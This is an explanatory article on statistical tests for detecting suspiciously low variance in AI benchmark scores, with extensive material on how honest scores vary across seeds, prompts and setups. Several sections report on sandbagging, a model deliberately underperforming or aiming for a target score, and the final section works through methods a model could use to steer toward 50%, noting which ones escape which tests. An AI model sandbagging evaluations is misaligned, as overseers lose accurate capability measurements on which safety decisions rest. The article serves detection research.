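# Statistical tests for suspiciously low variance in AI evaluation results

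## Why an evaluation score should vary, and who might steer it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations that yield a number use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. The score is the share of right answers. Developers advertise these scores and use them to judge whether a model is safe to release, so someone often has a reason to prefer one score to another.

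An AI model that takes the same test twice will usually get slightly different scores by chance, and statisticians can estimate roughly how different they should be. A set of results can therefore look wrong because the scores vary too much or because they vary too little. Researchers who check published science for errors and fabrication have built several tests to detect the second problem. Their field is called forensic metascience, as in the title of Heathers's *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025). A newer question is whether the same tests could show that an AI model, or the company behind it, is steering evaluation scores toward a chosen value.

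### From answers to a score

GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, describes it as one of the simpler benchmarks to set up. The tester needs the questions, the answers and a template with instructions for how the model should reply. A run is one pass of a model over all 198 questions, and it gives one score. A model that gets 152 questions right scores 152/198, or 76.8%.

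A second run may give a score of 149 or 156 because a language model's answers are partly random. The model writes its answer a piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The seed is the number that starts this random process. The same seed should reproduce the same draws, while a new seed gives a new set of answers and possibly a new score. Training also involves random draws, so repeating it with a new seed produces a slightly different model.

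A setting called temperature controls how random the model's output is. At temperature zero the software always picks the likeliest next piece of text, which is enough to make repeated runs come out nearly alike. Epoch AI found that four popular testing tools had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1 for this benchmark.

Because of the random draws, a model has a success chance on each question, which is the probability of getting that question right on a fresh attempt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for AI testers, splits the score on each question into a fixed part, which is this chance, and a random part that averages to zero.

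### How far a score strays by luck

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and has a 50% chance of getting each one right, like a coin toss. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean score per question is 0.5, and each answer's score is 0.5 away from it. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.5, and is in the same units as the scores.

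Over many questions, lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel. With 100 independent questions, the variance of the average is 0.25 ÷ 100 = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05 or 5 percentage points, is the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have if the run were repeated many times. About 73% of honest runs should score between 45% and 55%, and about 96% between 40% and 60%.

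The standard error shrinks slowly as questions are added, and halving it to 2.5 points takes 400 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* illustrates the effect with two invented models. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, each model's standard error is 0.7 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, each model's standard error is about 3 points. The gap between the two models is also about 3 points, so a new set of problems could easily reverse their order.

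Real results vary in much the same way. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. If each question is treated as a weighted coin flip, a single run scoring 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so 74% and 80% are each one standard error away. Because of this variation, testers usually run such a benchmark between 8 and 32 times and average the scores.

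The coin comparison overstates the luck involved in rerunning the same questions. A model that always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong will score exactly 50% on every run, without any manipulation. Working out how much scores should vary on a real benchmark takes more care. NIST, the US standards agency, devoted a report to the problem in February 2026, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks.

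### Too little spread

Ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times and report the number of heads. The standard error of each count is 5, so a typical set of reports would include a few in the low or middle forties and a few in the high fifties. If the reports ran from 25 to 75, one would suspect that some of the coins were biased. Scientists ordinarily use statistics in this way, to test whether results differ by more than chance allows.

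Now suppose all ten people report exactly 50. No single report is odd, since 50 is the most likely result and a fair coin gives it about 8% of the time. But the chance of ten such reports is about one in a hundred billion. The chance that all ten report the same number, whatever it is, is only about four times as large. Near agreement can also be suspicious. One person has a 38% chance of getting between 48 and 52 heads, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 15,000.

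A left-tail test turns this intuition into a procedure. If honest tossers repeated the ten-person exercise many thousands of times, and someone plotted the variance of the ten reports from each repetition, with the smallest on the left, most of the variances would lie around 25, the square of the standard error. An ordinary test checks whether the observed variance falls at the right-hand end of the plot, where the reports disagree too much. A left-tail test instead calculates how often chance alone would give a variance as small as the one observed.

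A tiny probability here is evidence against the claim that ten people independently tossed fair coins 100 times each, but it doesn't show what happened instead. They may have made the numbers up, or kept starting again until they got 50. With AI scores, the cause may also be more mundane, such as an engineer leaving the seed fixed and so running the same random draw ten times.

### Developers and their targets

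Steering is any process, in the model or at the developer, that moves a score toward a chosen value, called the target. An obvious target for a developer is one point above a rival's published result, because that is enough for a headline and attracts less scrutiny than a much larger lead.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after serving as its chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the results for Llama 4, the company's flagship language model of April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This raises scores without making them agree with one another, so there is no particular reason to expect a left-tail test to catch it.

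Steering can also be much less blatant. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual margins of error leave out the variation that comes from the wording of the prompt, the temperature, and the choice of a second model to mark the answers. Developers can exploit that variation instead of improving the model, and the room for doing so can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Every developer has to choose some scaffold, so the choice alone is not evidence of bad faith.

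Safety thresholds can instead give developers a reason to want lower scores. Several AI companies have committed to stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and those safeguards take time and money. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI did not steer its result, since it declared the threshold crossed, but the case shows the delays and restrictions a developer might avoid with a result just below the threshold.

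Someone steering a score sometimes has a specific threshold to stay below. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report accompanying the model's release), Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as a sign of notable capability. The model scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. These results contributed to Anthropic's conclusion that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training produce biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic kept the protections it already applied to earlier models, including automatic filters and controls on who may bypass them.

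The 0.81 is on the side of the threshold that is inconvenient for the developer, so it is hardly suspicious, but it is close to the threshold. On a 100-question test, the standard error at that score would be 4 points. The virology tasks are not tests of that form, but the comparison suggests how little a single point may mean. Another benchmark in the same document shows the noise. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which swapped their order. Anthropic does not regard these as meaningful differences in capability.

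Anthropic based its decision on both the 0.80 mark and the findings of experts who probed the model by hand, and it had treated earlier models as dangerous in this respect out of caution. A developer that follows such a procedure gains less from nudging one score. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a far more mechanical rule from 2025, under which xAI would accept the risk of releasing a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying. A rule like that gives anyone who wants to steer the result an exact target. Under the framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) still requires evaluations before public release, but weighs them with other evidence in an overall judgment.

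### Models that underperform

The model itself may steer its score. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation" and notes that both developers and models may have an incentive for it. The word "strategic" excludes low scores caused by ordinary safety training, such as when a model declines to answer a virology test's questions about dangerous viruses. To avoid such refusals, Anthropic took several of its virology scores from an earlier version of the model without that training.

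Here, a model has a motive if information about the consequences of a score changes how well it performs. This assumes nothing about its inner life. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of helping as many users as possible. They told it that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead to retraining that would stop it from helping users, so it should quietly underperform. They then asked it harmless questions, with or without a note labelling them as part of a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". A gap in performance between the two conditions would reveal sandbagging. The instructions set a ceiling but no exact score, so the model could score anywhere below the ceiling.

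Models can also aim for a particular score. Van der Weij and colleagues got both large and small models to hit specified scores, some through instructions alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and then asked them to reach set levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag. However, models that state an intention to underperform do not always do so. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models given programming tasks wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, but then produced correct code.

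These results show that models can sandbag when instructed to, but they are much weaker evidence of how often models do so unprompted. The same limit applies to a recent finding from OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, it could underperform without detection. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at the company, said he was very worried that the model was already doing so on safety-related tasks. His worry is not a measurement, but it explains the appeal of a check that uses only the scores and does not depend on the model's written reasoning.

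### Three questions to ask of a set of scores

Forensic metascience offers tests for three questions. The first is whether results agree too closely, as with the ten reports of 50 heads. The test of insufficient variance, a left-tail test, checks for this. The second is whether there are too many successes. Suppose a developer reports beating its rival on all ten benchmarks, but given the sizes of the tests and of the true lead, it had only a 60% chance of winning each comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of winning all ten is about 0.6%. The excess-significance test looks for this kind of surplus. The third is whether the numbers are arithmetically possible, which a check called GRIM tests. On a 20-question test with one mark per question, every single-run score is a multiple of 5%, so a reported 77% must be a mistake, an invention, or an average over several runs.

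## How much honest scores vary across seeds, questions and prompts

A left-tail test needs an estimate of how much an honest model's scores would vary. If the estimate is too high, honest scores will look suspiciously close together. The most familiar formula, the binomial one used for coin tosses, nearly always overestimates the variation when a model retakes the same questions. In published data, the error is sometimes large enough to flag researchers who had no reason to steer their results.

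### Luck in the answers and luck in the questions

A benchmark score depends on luck in two ways. The model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and it might have scored higher or lower if the benchmark's makers had written different questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measures both sources, calling the first prediction noise and the second data noise, and credits the distinction to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

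The split is exact. Write pᵢ for the model's success chance on question i, and p for the average of these chances over all N questions. Suppose someone picks one question at random and marks a single attempt at it as 1 or 0. The variance of that mark is p(1 − p), as for a coin that lands heads with probability p, and it divides into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

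The average of (pᵢ − p)² measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how unpredictable the model's answers are on a given question.

On a 100-question test, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the other 50. Its average chance, p, is 50%, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Differences in difficulty account for 0.16 of this and randomness in the answers for 0.09. Only the answers change when the test is rerun, so the variance of the score is 0.09 ÷ 100 and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. Drawing 100 new questions from a large pool for every run would add the 0.16 back and raise the standard deviation to 5 points.

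The naive binomial variance, p(1 − p)/N, is therefore correct for fresh questions but wrong for reruns on the same questions, which are the data testers usually have.

### The baseline for repeated runs

The mark on a single attempt at question i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the answers to different questions are independent, these variances add up, and dividing the total mark by N divides its variance by N²:

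baseline variance = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

Testers rarely publish success chances question by question, but many publish pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is simply the average score. A second attempt adds something only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which on question i has probability (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ. Pass@2 therefore exceeds pass@1 by exactly the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and

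baseline variance = (pass@2 − pass@1) / N

The baseline never exceeds the naive binomial variance. In the split above, the naive variance is larger by the average of (pᵢ − p)² divided by N, and an average of squares cannot be negative. The two are equal only if the model has the same probability of answering each question correctly. Random guessing on four-option questions meets this condition because each probability is 25%, and Wang found that models scoring near chance on MMLU came closer to this pattern.

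Wang found that, across many benchmarks, a model's chances of answering each question correctly roughly follow a U-shaped curve, Beta(p, 1 − p), with most questions near 0 or near 1. Under that curve, the baseline is exactly half the naive variance, so the standard deviation is about 71% of the naive one. Better models also tended to have more extreme chances, which would make the naive formula less accurate as models improve.

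The discrepancy was larger on one set of coding problems. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. For the typical model, unpredictable answers accounted for only about a quarter of the total variance, so the true standard deviation across reruns was half the naive one. This ratio ranged from about 22% to 64% across the 16 models. When applied to all the answers pooled together, the same binomial calculation also gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, because it treats five attempts at one problem as attempts at five different problems. These figures come from one benchmark at one temperature.

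A tester who keeps the individual answers can estimate the baseline from a few runs. If a model got a question right c times in K runs, an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is c(K − c) divided by K(K − 1). With two runs, the average of this estimate over all questions is half the share of questions on which the outcome changed. Zhou concludes that two or three runs are enough.

Estimating the baseline from the run totals alone is much less accurate than estimating it from the answers. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 coin-flip questions, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the answers. The typical error was about 70% of the baseline with the totals and about 3% with the answers.

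The baseline variance should come from runs other than those under suspicion. If the suspect results were ten copies of a single run, a baseline estimated from them would be zero, and the identical scores would look normal.

### Ten runs of the same agents

The largest direct measurement is of agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in one configuration, with runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%.

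Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a warning that scores vary a lot, and that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. Yet in all 12 configurations, the standard deviation is lower than the naive formula predicts.

Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in the simpler of the two scaffolds, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The naive formula gives √(0.635 × 0.365 ÷ 500), or 2.15 points. A left-tail test based on that figure gives a chi-square statistic of about 2.35 on 9 degrees of freedom. If the formula were right, a value that low would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The test therefore flags these honest scores at the usual 5% cutoff, even though they come from a study arguing that scores vary more than people think.

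The same naive test flags four of the 12 configurations, whereas a correct test at that cutoff would flag fewer than one on average. The chi-square calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from that shape in 11 of the 12 groups.

Their other figures for Devstral-2 give a better baseline. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, and it solved 49.1% of tasks on all five attempts (pass^5). The difference, 27.1%, is the average chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. Writing x for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), that chance is 5x(1 − x) for a single task, so x(1 − x) averages 0.0542. Since x is at most a quarter, its average lies between 0.0542 and 0.0723. Over 500 tasks this puts the baseline standard deviation between 1.04 and 1.20 points, so the measured 1.1 is unremarkable.

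The results for DeepSWE-preview in the other scaffold are similar. Its pass@5 of 52.9% and pass^5 of 15.5% imply a baseline of 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with a measured figure of 1.5 and a naive figure of 2.1.

### Agents that nearly always repeat themselves

The discrepancy can be much greater when an agent is good at its tasks. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, attempted the same 50 tasks five times. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs, six in none, and the other two in four runs each.

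Pass@1 was 87.2% and pass@2 was 88.0%, so the baseline variance is 0.008 ÷ 50 and the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, compared with 4.7 points from the naive formula. Counting partial credit, the agent scored 91.6% in four of the runs and 87.6% in the other. Four identical scores out of five can easily occur by chance. If the agent has an 80% chance of completing each of the two unreliable tasks, there is about a 41% chance that it completes both in at least four of five runs. The measured standard deviation was 1.8 points, slightly above the baseline, but a left-tail test using the naive figure would still have flagged these runs, with a p-value of about 3%.

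Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with faster communication between the agent and the desktop. Five tasks varied instead of two, and the baseline rose to 2.0 points, compared with the naive figure of 4.8. Even a change that seems unrelated to ability can alter the baseline, so a tester cannot safely reuse a baseline from one setup in another.

The naive formula is more accurate for a less reliable agent. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose the instability of their benchmark for coding assistants. Over five runs of 32 scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The baseline standard deviation calculated from the published counts is 6.3 points, compared with 7.9 from the naive formula. No single correction factor would suit both this agent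 and GPT-6 Astra.

Close scores are also common in smaller repeat studies. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, ten models each made five runs. The outcome was the same in all five runs for 82.5% of model-task pairs. The number of tasks passed, out of 28, had an average standard deviation of 0.94. One model passed 10 or 11 tasks in every run, whereas the naive formula would give a standard deviation of about 2.5 tasks.

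*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models, ran every benchmark three times, changing only the seed, and almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, but 3.1 on one benchmark. Three scores within a point of each other are therefore common, and even a correct left-tail test can tell us little about them unless we know the benchmark's size and the chances of success.

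Some benchmarks score each task on a scale instead of as right or wrong. The calculation is the same, with the variance of each task's scores in place of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but the scoring may also add noise. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents points for making scientific programs run faster, and timings fluctuate. Scoring the same finished programs again moved an agent's result by about 1.5 points. Fresh runs varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview, each based on three runs.

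### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the randomness in short answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that two temperature-zero runs with the same wording differed in correctness on 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, those rates imply a baseline standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 points, whereas the naive formula gives up to 1.6 points.

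*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point for one model over three seeds at temperature zero. It warns that these figures don't show how the model would do on other questions, which is the larger uncertainty.

For agents, lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, and in four it increased. Devstral-2's standard deviation rose from 1.1 to 1.6 points in the simpler scaffold. Runs can still differ at temperature zero because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the agent writes, and the agent then builds on it.

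In one pair of runs at temperature zero, an agent fixing a bug in the web framework Django wrote the same first 93 tokens, or pieces of text. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The software around the model also makes scores vary. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) ran a coding agent at temperature zero on 50 web projects, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. Between two runs, 113 of 980 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some differences arose because the agent tried to use a server before it had finished starting, or because a slow connection cut off a command.

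Yang and colleagues treat all 113 changes as noise. That probably overstates the noise, since one of the two runs included automated feedback after a failed first attempt, and an agent that then completes the task can go on to later ones. But large changes also occurred in projects where the feedback was off. In one project, the share of tasks completed within two attempts went from 50% to 0%.

That swing is larger than the baseline formula allows. If the 20 tasks in a project were independent, the standard deviation of its score could be at most 11 points. In this benchmark, however, an agent that fails a task twice must skip all the later ones, so one early mistake can make the whole project fail. Because the tasks tend to succeed or fail together, their variances no longer add up, and scores can vary more than even the naive formula allows. The tester can still get a sound baseline by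 treating each project as a single item and measuring how much its total varies.

### Prompts and test setups

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* measures how much variation rewording adds by comparing five attempts at one wording of a question with one attempt at each of five equivalent wordings, all at a temperature of 0.7. Using different wordings raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share with five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark.

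A wider gap between those two shares means a larger baseline variance, by the same algebra as for Devstral-2. If each run rewords every question, the tester can still use (pass@2 − pass@1)/N, provided the two attempts behind pass@2 also use separately chosen wordings. An estimate from one fixed wording would be too low, so a left-tail test based on it would miss some scores that agree too closely.

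More often, a tester changes one template that applies to the whole benchmark. A clearer instruction about answer format may help on hundreds of questions at once, so the effects do not cancel. The variance of the score is then the ordinary baseline plus the variance, across templates, of the model's average chance of success. This second term does not shrink as the benchmark grows.

The variation added by prompt wording has to be measured, and it differs greatly between models. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by tens of points, and proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy across equivalent wordings alongside the usual figure. But Epoch AI considers the effect typically small for current reasoning models on simple benchmarks. This is consistent with its GPQA Diamond results, which ranged from 74% to 80%, within ordinary variation.

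Changes to the rest of the setup can affect scores far more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports results under two conditions. The standard condition gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry notes forward. The other uses the developer's own tools for managing long tasks, such as preserving the model's earlier reasoning between requests. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% under the standard condition and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools.

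Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a score of 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The 30-point gap is a lasting effect of the setup, so calculations of chance variation should exclude it.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting services, some services returned empty or cut-off answers, which counted as wrong. The setting for how long the model should reason never reached one service, so the model performed alike at all three effort levels. Outsiders who see only the published scores would have trouble telling this fault from a suspiciously constant result.

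### Training seeds

Training with a new seed produces a new model, whose score may differ for reasons that rerunning the old model would not reveal. Wang points out that the baseline formula does not hold here because it assumes that chance variation is independent across questions. A model that learns chemistry a little better during training will do better on all the chemistry questions. The variance between retrained models therefore includes the covariances between questions whose scores tend to move together, and the total may be above or below the value used in a standard test.

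Wang found that pairs of models that differed only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The pairs showed such differences less often than chance would predict on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage.

The effect can be large in small projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains models to reason in Greek, reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points in accuracy and treats differences between single training runs at that scale as noise. Repeating the training of a leading company's main model would be very expensive, so outsiders will rarely have a measured baseline for it.

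Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a partial substitute. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten of which differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that were noisy in either respect also tended to be noisy between the last few saved versions of a single model, which developers keep anyway. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the scores of the last 30 versions of one model of that size spanned 1.7 percentage points. The relationship helps identify noisy benchmarks, but Heineman and colleagues established it on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

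### Scores near the ceiling

Scores vary less by chance when a model answers almost everything correctly. At an average of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 98.5% it is about 0.015. At 100% it is zero, so the scores must be identical. In the Greek experiments, the share of reasoning written in Greek was 100% for all three seeds, while the accuracy of the same models varied by several points.

Different models can also get the same score. In ARC Prize's list for October and November 2026, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three benchmarks. If a benchmark of 200 questions had three faulty ones that no model could get right, every model that answered the rest correctly would score 98.5% on every run. The published totals are not enough to tell whether ARC-AGI-1 has such questions, but an explanation of this kind is more plausible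 than three competitors aiming for the same number.

Ties can also occur below the ceiling, especially on short tests. In Aggarwal and colleagues' desktop experiments, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored 91.6%. With 50 tasks, one more success adds 2 points, so only a few different scores are possible among good agents.

The table sets out which baseline to use, depending on what changed between the scores.

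| What changed between the scores | Right baseline for the variance | Result of using p(1 − p)/N instead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers: same model, questions and prompt | (pass@2 − pass@1)/N, however low the temperature or high the score | Honest scores look too close together |
| The questions: a fresh random set for each run | p(1 − p)/N | Correct |
| The model: two models, one run each on the same questions | For the difference between their scores, the sum of the two models' baselines | Often about right for models with similar scores, because each baseline tends to be about half of it |
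| The wording of each question, chosen afresh | (pass@2 − pass@1)/N, with separately chosen wordings for the two attempts | Honest scores look too close together |
| One prompt template for the whole benchmark | The ordinary baseline plus the measured variance between templates | Wrong in either direction |
| The scaffold or other test setup | None: compare scores only within one setup | Meaningless |
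| The training seed | Variance measured across retrained models | Wrong in either direction |
| The answers, on tasks that depend on earlier tasks | Sum of the measured variances of whole projects' totals, divided by N² | Can be too low, which hides scores that agree too closely |

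## How steering toward a target changes the variance of scores

The baseline variance is the sum of the variances of individual answers, which is correct only if the answers are independent. Steering may make them dependent. Depending on the method, steered scores can vary less than unsteered scores, more, or by the same amount.

### Answers that offset each other

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and its answers are independent, it gets both right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time. If it instead always gets exactly one right, its total score never changes, even though its chance of success on each question is still 50%.

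Covariance captures the difference between the two cases. For questions i and j it is

Cov(i, j) = (chance that both are right) − pᵢpⱼ

With independent answers this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the model always gets exactly one right, it is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. For a test of N questions,

variance of the score = baseline variance + (2/N²) × [sum of Cov(i, j) over all pairs]

In the example, the baseline is 0.125 and the second term is −0.125, so the variance is zero. In general, a score's variance can be lower than its baseline only if the covariances sum to a negative number. This means that, over the test as a whole, success on one question makes success on others less likely.

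Steering can have a tiny effect on any single pair of questions. Suppose all 500 questions on a test have the same success chance, and every pair has the same correlation r, which is the covariance divided by the variance of one answer. The variance of the score is then the baseline multiplied by 1 + 499r. A correlation of about −0.002 removes all the variation. Detecting a correlation that weak from one pair of questions would take around a million runs, but ten runs with identical totals would reveal it. A correlation of +0.01 makes the variance about six times the baseline.

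### How one answer can depend on another

Answers can offset each other only if information passes between them. If the tester puts many questions in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and adjust the later ones. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can do the same. A person can also steer the scores by changing answers after marking or by choosing which totals to publish.

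A model can hit a target score without seeing the whole benchmark in one conversation. If a tester presents 500 questions in pairs, a capable model can answer one right and one wrong in each pair and score exactly 250 without keeping a running total.

A model that answers each question in a fresh conversation, with independent random draws, has no such channel. All the covariances are therefore zero, and the variance of its score equals its baseline, even if the model is sandbagging. But that baseline is then calculated from the model's chances of success while sandbagging, which may be very different from its chances when answering honestly.

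One exception is when every prompt in a run contains the same date or run number, which the model could use to choose which half of the questions to fail. The individual answers would then change from run to run while the total stayed the same. A tester can prevent this by removing the shared text.

As in the two-question example, current models produce offsetting answers when they can see their earlier ones. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49% and the model made two choices in one response, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1".

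They also asked for ten choices per response, each with a 15% probability of "1", and repeated this 1,000 times. Independent draws would give exactly one "1" in about 35% of responses, and three or more in about 18%. The number of "1"s per response varied less than this for all five models, and for most of them it clustered heavily around one. Qwen 3 gave no "1" at all in 98.8% of its responses, so its totals varied little but didn't match the requested probability.

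In a related experiment, Gu, De and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw random digits with all its previous draws in context. The digits appeared about equally often overall, but each draw tended to differ from the last several, which produced small negative correlations.

None of these tasks had right answers, so they show only that the mechanism exists. The mechanism is also not always accurate over long sequences. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 probability distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 draws in one response, the typical model matched only 7% of the distributions, and the best matched 40%. The match tended to get worse as the sequence grew longer. A model that tries to keep a tally over 500 questions may therefore drift unless it writes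 the count down.

### Three ways to score 50%

Suppose a model could answer all 500 questions on a benchmark correctly but steers toward a score of 50%. For comparison, an honest model that scores 50% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points over repeated runs, if its chances of answering each question correctly follow the U-shaped curve that Wang found across many benchmarks.

A model can hit its target by keeping a running count of its correct answers. The simplest method is to alternate right and wrong answers, which gives exactly 250 every time. The model could also answer the first 400 questions right or wrong at random and use the last 100 to correct the total. After 400 questions the standard deviation of the count is 10, and the last 100 answers can make up a surplus or shortfall of up to 50, so the model would miss 250 less than once in a million runs. A left-tail test would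 easily detect this lack of variation, since an honest model's score should vary by 1.6 points.

The model might instead give each question an independent 50% chance of a deliberate mistake. The score then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ 500), or 2.24 points, compared with the honest model's 1.6. None of the 12 honest configurations in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, which also used 500 tasks, varied this much. Their standard deviations ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 points, though the comparison is rough because their scores ranged from about 16% to 64%.

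The variation is larger because the steered model treats easy and hard questions alike. To detect the difference, a tester needs an ordinary right-tail test, a baseline from honest models of similar accuracy, and a fair number of runs. At the usual 5% cutoff, the tester would detect the steering only about half the time with ten runs, and about 85% of the time with 30. Comparing the model with its own baseline would not detect the steering, because (pass@2 − pass@1)/N also gives 2.24 points.

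The model could fail the same 250 questions on every run, which would make its score exactly 50% for every seed. Comparing these scores with the model's own baseline would also fail to expose the steering, because pass@2 equals pass@1 and the formula therefore predicts zero variance. The scores would look suspicious against the honest model's baseline, but so would the scores of an honest agent that is very consistent, like GPT-6 Astra on its 50 desktop tasks.

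Now suppose the tester draws 500 new questions from a very large pool for each run, and the model's rule makes it fail half of that pool. Each new question is equally likely to come from either half, so the standard deviation is again 2.24 points. It is also 2.24 points for random errors and for the honest model, whose score varies with the difficulty of the questions drawn as well as with chance in its answers.

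If a model answers each question in isolation and averages 50%, its scores on fresh questions must have a standard deviation of 2.24 points, however it chooses its mistakes. This is because it always has a 50% chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Only a model that keeps a running count, or a person who interferes with the totals, can make the standard deviation smaller. Fresh questions are particularly useful for testing because the tester doesn't need to know the model's chance of success on each question, and an unusually consistent model can't explain scores that agree too closely.

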